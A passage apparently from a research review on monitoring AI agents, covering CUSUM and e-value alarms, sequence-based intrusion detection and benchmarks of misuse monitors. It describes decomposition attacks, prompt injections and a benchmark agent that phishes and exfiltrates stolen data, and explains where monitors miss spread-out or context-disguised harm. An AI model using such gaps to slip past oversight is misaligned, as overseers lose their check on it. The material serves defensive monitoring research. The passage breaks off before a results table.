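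The test is efficient, but it assumes that an episode is good or bad from the first response to the last. Once it has cleared an agent, it checks no further responses, so it would miss any misbehavior that starts later.

Ewing Page's *CUSUM* (short for "cumulative sum"), published in 1954 for inspecting factory output, is designed for a change at an unknown time. It keeps one number, g, which starts at 0 and changes after each response:

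g(new) = max(0, g(old) + score − k)

The constant k lies between the average score of good behaviour and the average score of the bad behaviour that the designer wants to catch. Good responses therefore pull g down to zero, and bad ones push it up. The monitor raises an alarm when g reaches a threshold h. Suppose suspicion scores run from 0 to 1, k is 0.4 and h is 0.7:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
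|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Score − k | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| g | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.8** |

The alarm comes at response 7, although a check that flags single scores above 0.9 would have flagged nothing. Without the floor at zero, the total would be only 0.6 at that point, because the low scores at the start would still offset the later high ones. In a long episode, this offset could hide a serious change for a long time.

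CUSUM is especially useful for failures that come in a burst. In the earlier example with normal scores, a burst might shift the scores of 20 consecutive responses out of 400 by 2. With false alarms at 1% per episode, a test on the highest score detects this about 34% of the time, and a test on the sum about 37%. A CUSUM with k = 1 and h = 5 detects it more than 99% of the time, with fewer false alarms.

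### Looking as often as one likes

An operator who watches an episode live may run an ordinary statistical test repeatedly and stop when the result looks bad. This raises the chance of a false alarm, as running many separate checks does. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the operator applies it ten times as the data grow, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

*E-values* avoid this. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the system is good. It works like the payoff of a fair bet against the system. Suppose a monitor marks 10% of an agent's responses as doubtful when the agent behaves well and 20% when it behaves badly. The operator starts with $1 and bets everything on each response. A doubtful mark multiplies the money by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and an unmarked response multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. If the agent is good, the average multiplier is 0.1 ×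 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the operator can't expect to gain.

A large gain is therefore evidence that the agent is bad. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the agent is good. For a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the operator raises an alarm at $100 and can check the total after every response. After 100 responses, the operator has about 3 cents if 10 were marked doubtful, about $85 if 20 were, and about $190 if 21 were, which triggers the alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses this kind of running product as a live alarm for a robot's estimate of its own position.

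These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test, but here the operator never clears the agent and can stop for any reason without invalidating the result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) also describes *e-detectors*, which use the same idea to detect a change at an unknown time, as CUSUM does. The guarantee still depends on the average multiplier being right, given everything that happened before. If doubtful marks come in clusters because some customers write about stolen cards, the bet isn't fair and the 1% limit no longer holds.

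### Delay and slow change

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but later detection. In CUSUM, a small extra delay can make false alarms much rarer. With normal scores, k = 0.5 and h = 4, a good agent causes a false alarm about once in 340 responses, and a shift of 1 leads to an alarm after about 8 responses on average. Raising the threshold h to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer, at about one in 940 responses, and lengthens the average delay to about 10 responses. How much the extra delay matters depends on what the agent does in those two responses, and it could make the payment in the first.

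Many dashboards instead average over a fixed window, such as the last 20 responses, and ignore older data. This works badly for slow change. If every response shifts by 0.2, the average over 20 responses moves by less than one standard deviation. Splitting the 400-response episode into 20 such windows detects only about 15% of diffuse failures at the same 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 95% for the full sum. A longer window would detect slow change better, but it dilutes a sudden change with many normal responses. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) shows one such case, an attack prompt in which the fixed-window average never crosses its threshold but a CUSUM does.

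CUSUM has no fixed memory, but its constant k also limits what it can detect. If k is 0.5, a permanent shift of 0.2 leaves the average change in g negative, so g keeps falling back toward zero. A designer who wants to detect both sudden and slow changes can run two CUSUMs with different values of k and divide the false-alarm allowance between them.

### What addition leaves out

If the refund agent pays before it checks that a coat has arrived, the transcript may contain the same responses, with the same scores, as when it checks first. The sum and the highest score are the same in any order, so neither can detect the mistake. CUSUM is sensitive to whether high scores come close together, but not to which action came first. Similarly, if each of three $180 payments gets a normal score, adding the scores doesn't show that the payments together exceed the agent's limit.

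Computer-security researchers met this problem long before language models. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, monitored *system calls*, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. They recorded which calls followed which in normal use, at distances of one, two, three or more places. One of their examples uses this normal sequence:

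open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

If "open" replaces the fourth call, the call itself is not unusual, because the program often opens files. But "open" has never come two places after "read" before, and three other pairs are also new. The method counts 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced more than 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 different pairs. Successful break-ins through sendmail and a printing program caused mismatches in 0.3% to 5.3% of comparisons. The researchers built their record of normal behaviour from artificial messages, so they did not learn how many false alarms real mail would cause. Later critics saw false alarms as a main weakness of the method. It also does not use the content of each call, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses programs normally would probably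 go undetected.

Forrest and colleagues still added up evidence at the end, but they first scored each call in relation to its neighbours. Sequence models generalise this by estimating the probability of each step given the steps before it. The *surprise* of a step is minus the logarithm of that probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence, so adding the surprises gives the surprise of the whole sequence. A payment before a check gets a high score if the model has learned that the check usually comes first. If the agent always pays first, a model trained on its behaviour will learn that order as normal, so a designer has to write a rule that the check comes first.

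A second line of security research looked for combinations across a user's whole history. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) studies attackers who want an image classifier to mislabel a slightly altered picture. An attacker who can see only the classifier's answers may have to try thousands of nearly identical pictures, which look harmless individually but suspicious as a series. The paper's defence stores each user's recent queries and measures the average distance between a new query and its 50 nearest neighbours among them. If the distance is too small, it flags the user and clears the stored queries.

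Two standard attacks took about 325,000 and 14,700 queries on average and triggered 6,377 and 288 detections, which is one detection per 51 queries in both cases. Because the defence needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything, it caught these attacks almost as soon as it could. Chen and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% per query, and the penalty for a detection was the loss of the account. At that rate, about 39% of harmless users would lose their accounts within 500 queries if false alarms were independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real use may require a lower rate. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) later derived upper limits on how many attacks such defences can detect at a given false-alarm rate, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

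### Sequential tests on language models and agents

Since 2025, several groups have applied these methods to language models. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) tried to predict during a run whether an agent would end with a wrong answer. A second model scored every step. The researchers used earlier runs to estimate how much more likely the scores so far were in a failed run than in a successful one.

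This estimated ratio is only approximately an e-value, so Ville's threshold does not strictly guarantee a limit on false alarms. The researchers therefore recorded the highest ratio that each successful run reached and set the threshold from those maxima. Each maximum comes from a whole run, so the threshold accounts for the number of checks and the dependence between steps. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, an operator needs at least 299 successful runs.

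On a set of trivia questions, with the false-alarm rate limited to 40%, the method detected 78% of failed runs with a false-alarm rate of 31%. The same procedure applied to single scores detected 36% of failed runs with a false-alarm rate of 12%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of accumulating evidence because the method that did so also raised more false alarms.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about such tests in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first score below a fixed threshold, set to keep false alarms per whole sequence within a limit. On mathematics problems and attempts to elicit harmful answers, their monitor rivalled the method of Sadhuka and colleagues and raised alarms earlier. That method, which is more complex, caught more failures on the mathematics problems but caught them later.

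Part of this difference may come from how the studies measure delay. Schirmer and colleagues averaged it only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the difficult ones can look faster. One wrong step can also ruin a mathematical solution, and a failure concentrated in one step favours a single threshold. The scores also already reflected the whole text up to that point, so the experiment did not compare pooling with judging responses in isolation.

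The quality of the scores mattered more than the method of pooling. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors detected over 90% of wrong solutions when they used scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps, and about 50% when they used the answering model's own confidence. Both studies allowed false-alarm rates of up to 50%, which is far too high for monitoring rare failures.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined CUSUM with a small sequence model that predicts how a conversation will develop, to detect conversations in which a user gradually leads a model to give harmful answers. The system detected 88.7% of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the model complied, with a false-alarm rate of 7.9%. Without CUSUM, it detected 93.8% of attacks, on average 1.49 turns before the model complied, but the false-alarm rate rose to 13.8%. Without the sequence model, it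 did worse on all three measures. The conversations averaged only about five turns, which left little room for evidence to accumulate, and GPT-4o wrote the harmless ones.

In his second paper, Corll tested whether CUSUM can catch an attacker who hides several weak instructions in the text that an agent reads. When the attacks were concentrated, CUSUM and the highest score did about equally well. When the instructions were spread out, CUSUM helped in one setting, where the detector scored them slightly higher than harmless text. In another setting, the detector scored both attacks and harmless actions at about 0.42, and no choice of k helped. The samples were tiny, with four attacks in the first setting and three in the second, but arithmetic supports the conclusion, because an average shift of zero still adds up to zero over more responses.

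Pooling can also amplify an error in the baseline. Suppose good responses score 0.05 on average instead of the assumed 0. In the earlier example with independent scores, this raises the false-alarm rate of the sum from 1% to about 9% over 400 responses, and to about 80% over 4,000.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's internal activity. It measures how far each new piece of text moves that activity in a direction associated with harm, and adds up the movements. On a test in which only about a quarter of the pieces carried any sign of an attack, small movements from harmless text added up and obscured those signs, and the monitor caught 7–40% of attacks, depending on the model. After the researchers removed the movements typical of harmless text from the calculation,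 it caught 60–85%. On a test in which every user turn advanced the attack, it caught all attacks with or without this correction.

These results are weaker evidence about pooling than they seem. When a monitor adds up successive changes in a model's internal state, the intermediate states cancel out, leaving the difference between the current state and the first one. The model has already combined the evidence by reading the conversation, and the monitor measures the result.

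## How AI failures are distributed within and across episodes

A designer choosing between the highest score and the sum needs to know how real failures are spread over a run. The simplest model treats errors at different steps as independent. If an agent has an 85% chance of getting each step right and never repairs an error, it completes ten steps without an error in about 20% of runs (0.85^10).

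*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) relates an agent's success rate per step to the length of task it can manage. If p is the success rate per step, the agent reaches an overall success rate s on tasks of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an overall rate of 50%, that means about 4 steps at 85% per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

Under these assumptions one wrong step ruins the run, so checking each response can greatly improve the success rate. If a monitor catches four in five wrong steps before the next one begins, and the agent then corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 15% to 3% and success over ten steps rises from 20% to 74%. A monitor that checks only the finished run can detect a failure, but the operator then has to start again with the same 20% chance of success. Every step is also assumed to be equally risky, so there is no reason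 to watch one part of a run more closely than another.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

METR, a research non-profit, measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then tests which of those tasks AI agents can complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a skilled person would need for a task fitted METR's results well. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It should reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated task lengths of 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio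 of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Less than a year later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord gave up the constant rate and accepted a reanalysis that used a more flexible curve with a shape parameter k. The risk of failure is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37. If agents really become less likely to fail as a task goes on, a monitor with a limited budget should use most of it on the beginnings of runs.

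That conclusion may rest on a statistical illusion, which Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a 10% risk, and neither risk ever changes. The agent succeeds at about 63% of 10-minute tasks and 47% of 20-minute tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant risk, the success rate on 20-minute tasks would be only about 39%, the square of the 10-minute rate. The risk appears to fall over time because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

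Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length, no matter how precise, cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task. Repeated runs can help determine whether it does. If the risk is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a 10-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 20-minute task of the same kind (47% in the example). If the risk rises, the second ten minutes of the long task are more dangerous than a fresh start, so two short successes are more common than one long one. They are less common if the risk falls.

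Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model for which the evidence clearly pointed to a falling risk. In an older release of the data, the evidence pointed to a rising risk for all five frontier models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five frontier models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, leaving out those with estimated times, the evidence did not clearly point to a rising risk for any of the ten frontier models.

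These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as the assumption that difficulty varies in the same way among tasks of different lengths. A rising risk could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time, without anything changing during the run. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though he checked it. The paper gives good reason not to concentrate monitoring on the start of a run, but only weak support for concentrating it on the end.

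Measuring when each run fails is more direct than inferring it from task lengths. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for episodes of up to 20 steps, estimating the chance that an agent makes the claim that ends its episode, given that it has not made it earlier. Even with this timing data, the failure rate can misleadingly appear to fall during an episode, because the runs still going at step 15 may again be the easy ones.

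### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by making every step equally easy. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models handled the first turn nearly perfectly. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half the runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, more than half would still have been free of errors after 68 turns.

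To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect. The models made more errors when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Because they changed the history themselves, this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, and that a long history alone does not explain the decline.

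Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Ordinary models still got worse when a prompt told them to write out their reasoning. Deleting the history helped these models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. The task is artificial, and real agents often have several correct ways to proceed, some of which let them undo a mistake.

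Where self-conditioning occurs, it strengthens the case for checking each response, because correcting one error also prevents some later ones. The best correction removes the wrong answer from the history, since a warning alone leaves it in the model's input. If nobody corrects the first error, the later ones cluster, and CUSUM detects clusters better than the highest score or the sum does.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. The 2026 paper also distinguishes two abilities that a model needs in a long run, processing the current item and keeping count of its position. At every step, the models read back the counter they had written, added one and wrote down the new count. Inserting blocks of text into the run damaged the counter far more than the processing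 of the current item. A monitor that looked at each step in isolation would therefore have found mostly competent work, and would have needed at least the previous count to detect the mistake.

Models can also forget instructions, and OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that its models remembered them less well on long runs. A refund agent might forget that a customer asked not to be contacted by phone, then make a call that is otherwise faultless. A monitor can check for this without reading the whole transcript if it keeps a copy of the instructions and compares each action with them. This gives a response-level verdict based on a small piece of episode history.

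### Harm spread over several turns

A user can also cause a failure to build up. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested models on 132 malicious goals, such as planning a campaign to draw particular teenagers into drug use. In one condition, a simulated user asked for the whole thing at once. In the other, the user worked towards the same goal over several turns, with each request building on the model's previous answer. The harm scores were:

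| Model | Whole goal in one request | Goal spread over a conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 14.4% |

The model is evidently much less reliable at refusing a harmful request when the request is split into parts. A monitor that judges each turn alone may have the same weakness, though the experiment did not test this. Some individual turns may have been plainly harmful, and a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to produce something harmful. The scores show that composed failures can be much easier to obtain than the equivalent concentrated ones, but they do not measure how common such attacks are, because the researchers chose goals that divide into at least three stages.

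### Do repeated runs fail on the same tasks?

METR's data suggest that when an AI agent repeats a task, it usually gets the same result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if an agent's chance of success depended only on the length of the task and each run were independent.

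An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different tasks in each run. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has a success rate of 50%, as does an agent with an even chance on every task. If each task is run four times, the first agent gets the same result in all four runs on every task, while the second does so on only one task in eight, on average. Real agents lie somewhere between the two. Zhao reports an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría which found that requiring success in all four of four runs, rather than in a single run, cut the length of task an agent could complete half the time by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. The factor would be four if the risk of failure were constant throughout a task and the runs were independent, and the length would not change if every run of a task gave the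 same result.

Part of the agreement between runs comes from using human time as the only guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI systems on average, so length barely predicts difficulty in that range. Even so, a fifth run of the same task usually adds little to the first four, and testing a different task may reveal more. An operator who looks for runs that disagree will miss every failure that all the runs share.

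An agent that fails the same task on every run may fail because of a different fault each time. To detect this, evaluators have to record more than whether each run passed or failed.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of mistake models make when they answer the same question many times. They divided the total error into two parts. *Bias* is the error of the model's average answer, so it measures mistakes that the model makes consistently. *Variance* measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. For measures based on squared distance, the equation is:

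error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For example, suppose an agent writes code for two tasks, each with one automatic test, and attempts each task ten times. It fails the first test every time, so the error is 1, all of it bias. It fails the second test five times, so the error is 0.5. The average result on that test is halfway between pass and fail, so bias² and variance are 0.25 each. Over both tasks, variance accounts for 0.25 of the total error of 1.5, or about 17%.

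The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and safety questions, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probabilities the models gave to each option. For software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

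In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because those questions were also harder, the researchers then compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although its average accuracy was about the same.

However, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning by itself probably does not cause incoherence. A model may reason longer on some attempts because it is unsure, and the same uncertainty may make its answers vary.

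Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias again fell faster than variance as the models grew.

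A model can become more incoherent without becoming less reliable, because incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. If bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, total error falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but incoherence rises from 33% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes further than their measurements. They could calculate bias only where a correct answer existed, and they believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect it to cause most of the error as models improve, which would be a systematic failure. Their measure is also based only on outcomes, so two attempts that fail the same software test because of different bugs count as the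 same mistake, and an agent that pursued one bad goal by many different means could look incoherent. The models date from 2025, so the levels they measured may not hold for current agents.

### What repetition can and cannot detect

The distinction matters for monitoring even if the forecast is wrong. Suppose the refund agent miscalculates 20% of refunds at random. Before paying, the shop can ask the agent for five independent proposals and use the amount most of them agree on. This gives the right amount in at least 94% of cases. With only two proposals, a disagreement is a sign of a possible error, but when the first proposal is correct, the second will be wrong 20% of the time and cause a false alarm.

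Now suppose the agent has misunderstood the shop's rule on delivery charges. All five proposals then agree on the same wrong answer, and this agreement makes the error look more trustworthy than a random one. To catch it, the shop needs to check the answers against something the agent didn't produce, such as the written policy or refunds that a person has calculated. Comparing them with last month's refunds may also reveal the error, but only if the misunderstanding began since then, for example with a software update.

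Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias did not change. In the earlier example of the test that the agent fails half the time, averaging five attempts would reduce variance from 0.25 to 0.05, but no amount of averaging would reduce the total error below the squared bias of 0.25.

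Repeating an action is harder than repeating an answer. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually cannot return the world to its earlier state. A shop, for example, cannot pay a refund five times to see whether the payments agree. But an agent can repeat a decision before acting on it. This is easier with a small unit, because generating five proposals for one payment takes far less computation than running five complete episodes.

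### Errors shared between models

A second model is an outside check only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an agent and its monitor each misjudge 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the monitor misses 10% of the agent's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of all cases, so the monitor misses 55% of the agent's errors. The monitor's accuracy is 90% either way, so an operator who tested it separately would not notice the difference.

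The size of the correlation for actual pairs of agent and monitor is uncertain. Hägele and colleagues cite three earlier studies as evidence that errors become more alike as models get larger. The METR data fit this loosely, since Nguyen and Fithian improved their predictions by using a statistical model that gives each task a single level of difficulty for all 26 systems. But two systems can find the same task difficult and make different mistakes on it. An operator can measure the overlap directly by giving the monitor cases that the agent is known to have got wrong.

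A fixed rule or a database lookup is less likely than another model to share a model's misunderstandings, whether it checks a response, an episode or a deployment period. This is a reason to keep simple response-level checks even where a more capable model reviews the whole episode.

### Matching the monitor to the failure

The table combines these findings with the calculations and experiments on detectors. "Measurement" means that someone has observed the pattern or tested the remedy, often only on artificial tasks.

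| Failure | Unit that should detect it | Scoring rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly wrong step (concentrated) | Response | Highest score | Reasoning, from the arithmetic of independent scores |
| Weak evidence in many responses (diffuse) | Episode, or several episodes pooled | Sum | Reasoning; small experiments gave mixed results |
| Errors that follow from an earlier error | Episode, while it is running | CUSUM | Measurement of the pattern by Sinha and colleagues; reasoning for the rule |
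| A forgotten instruction or lost count | Response, with a stored record of the episode | Comparison of each step with the record | Measurement of damaged counts in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*; reasoning for the rule |
| Acceptable steps that add up to harm (composed) | Episode, or response with a memory of it | Running total, or a rule about combinations and order | Measurement of the pattern by Guo and colleagues; measurement of a running total in the calendar experiment |
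| A difference between episodes (comparative) | Two or more episodes | Explicit comparison of a chosen part | Measurement, mostly on synthetic cases |
| Random error | Repeated decisions or runs on the same task | Disagreement, majority or average | Measurement of averaging by Hägele and colleagues; reasoning for the alarm |
| Systematic error | Any unit, with an outside reference; otherwise another period or model | Difference from the reference | Measurement that averaging does not help; reasoning for the comparison with other periods and models |

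## Experiments within one episode: does reading the whole transcript help?

Reading more of an episode helps only if the monitor uses the extra material. Researchers can test this by showing monitors different amounts of the same episode. Few studies isolate this effect, because the monitor that sees more of the episode often has different instructions or training too.

### The same monitor with and without the history

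*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) comes closest to a clean test. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of tool-using agents, with two kinds of attack. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful goal into several requests, usually about seven, that each look innocent. In a *prompt injection*, the agent reads a harmful instruction from an outside source, such as an email, and obeys it as if the user had written it.

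Three of the monitors differ in what they read and what they judge:

- The *single-message monitor* reads only the agent's current message and rates the action in it.
- The *history monitor* reads everything up to that message and also rates only the agent's current action.
- The *intent monitor* reads the same history but scores every message, including those from the user and the tools, and judges whether the tasks together have a harmful purpose.

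Each monitor gives suspicion scores from 1 to 10 while the episode unfolds, and one score at or above the threshold flags the episode. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. They counted false alarms per transcript, which keeps the comparison fair between monitors that score different numbers of messages. With the open model Gemma 4 26B as the monitor, the detection rates were:

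| Monitor | Decomposition attacks | Prompt injections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single-message | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| History | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Intent | 95.6% | could not meet the 10% limit |

Reading the history reduced the share of missed decomposition attacks from about 22% to 6%. The single-message monitor and the history monitor are both response-level monitors because they judge one action at a time. The gain therefore came from reading more and did not require judging the whole episode.

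Judging the whole conversation added only about one percentage point on decomposition attacks, and it failed on injections. Even at its best threshold, the intent monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts, in which the agent received a malicious instruction and ignored it. The text the agent read was as alarming as in a successful attack, and only the agent's behaviour differed. This test is harder than ordinary use, where most harmless episodes contain no malicious instruction.

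The idea of judging a growing series of requests together comes from Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025), who built monitors for decomposition attacks. They also found that harmful goals become harder to recognise when the user mixes in unrelated harmless requests. When Pramod and colleagues retested the prompts from that study, the basic version detected 94% of decomposition attacks but did no better than guessing on injections, which Chen's group had not designed it to detect.

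Gemma also wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so these transcripts may have been unusually easy for the monitor to interpret. The 10% false-alarm limit is far too high for rare failures.

### Right about the episode, but too late

A detection rate does not show whether the monitor raised the alarm in time. In one of the benchmark's transcripts, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back and logs in with them. It decides to mail the stolen data to the attacker at message 67 and does so at message 68. A monitor that flags the episode at message 71 classifies it correctly, but the attacker already has the data.

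A flag at message 1 would be too early, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a *harm window*, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it completes the attacker's goal. Here, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit for an attack only if its first flag falls inside the window, so it cannot get credit by flagging every message.

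The next table gives the share of attacks whose first flag fell inside the window. It includes an *extracting monitor*, in which one model call copies relevant passages from the history and a second call scores them.

| Monitor | Decomposition attacks | Prompt injections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single-message | 33% | 62% |
| History | 43% | 95% |
| Intent | 17% | could not meet the 10% limit |
| Extracting | 50% | 90% |

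Reading the history helped here too, but no monitor timed its flag correctly on more than half of the decomposition attacks. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, many of them responding to preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. The intent monitor usually flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment, and when the researchers allowed for this, it did about as well as the history monitor.

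The scoring rule is harsh on early flags. A flag at message 24 gets no credit, just like one at message 71, even though the earlier flag would have stopped the theft. For 20 of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, the transcript already contained something harmful. When they started the window four messages earlier, the scores of five monitors rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. Reporting early, timely and late flags separately would be more informative, since an operator who can pause an agent with little disruption may not mind stopping it a few messages too soon.

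The exact numbers are also uncertain. A language model marked where each decomposition attack became harmful, but when different models labeled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of cases. The researchers also picked the best threshold for each monitor on the test data. When they set the thresholds using separate data, Gemma's scores for timely flags on decomposition attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

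The researchers tested whether monitors respond to the agent's behaviour or to the user's request by making copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful step. With most of the ten models tested, monitors that were supposed to judge only the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these refusals. These flags are false alarms if the purpose is to stop the agent, but useful if it is to find users who attempt phishing. Benchmark designers therefore have to specify what a flag is for before they can count errors.

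### What context adds, and what it can hide

History can help a monitor because the same command may be harmless or harmful depending on its purpose. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CUAHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for agents that operate a computer. An agent creates a folder called "upload" and copies the user's pictures into it. A monitor that received only these commands classified them as ordinary file management. When it also received the task instruction and the agent's written reasoning, which mentioned a "stealthy" transfer, it flagged the task.

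Context can also make a harmful action look innocent. Another agent had instructions to overheat a processor until the computer shut down. The monitor flagged the agent's commands when it saw only those, but when it also saw the agent's reasoning, it classified them as a legitimate stress test. Claude Code's classifier made a similar mistake when it treated something earlier in a session as consent.

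On average, context helped in this study. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitored an agent built on the same model, it detected 75.0% of malicious tasks when it saw the instruction and reasoning, and 63.9% when it saw neither. However, the lower figure excludes about 16 of the 52 tasks, which the agent refused immediately, so the two figures cover different sets of tasks. The instruction also often states the harmful purpose openly, which makes monitoring much easier than with an ordinary history of actions.

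Tian and colleagues also compared two ways of judging a whole episode. The standard monitor checked every step and called the task malicious if it flagged any of them. Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation condenses the parts first and then judges them together. The first version of the paper reports an improvement of 3.9% from summarisation, and a later version, which covers newer models such as GPT-5, reports up to 13%.

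If these figures are percentage points, they correspond to about two and seven additional tasks out of 52. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, and "up to" describes the best case. Most of the runs also took no more than ten steps, so there was little for a summary to combine.

More seriously, the study measured detection only on malicious tasks. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, so the summaries may simply have made the monitor more likely to flag any task, malicious or not. The results therefore give little reason to adopt or reject summaries.

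### Monitors trained on whole conversations

Training can teach a monitor to use the history better. Guo and colleagues, whose experiment showed how much harm users can obtain by spreading a goal over several turns, also built a monitor called TrajSafe. It takes part in a conversation between three models:

1. A simulated user writes a message.
2. TrajSafe reads the conversation so far and either stays silent or gives the assistant an instruction. It can tell the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, leave out some details, steer towards a safer goal or refuse.
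3. The assistant answers with this instruction in view.

TrajSafe learns from how conversations end. During training, it tries two alternative interventions at each turn, and the conversation continues separately after each. Half of the reward depends on how harmless the resulting conversation is. The other half is highest when TrajSafe stays silent with harmless users and intervenes once or twice with malicious ones.

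The researchers tested it on 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the results were:

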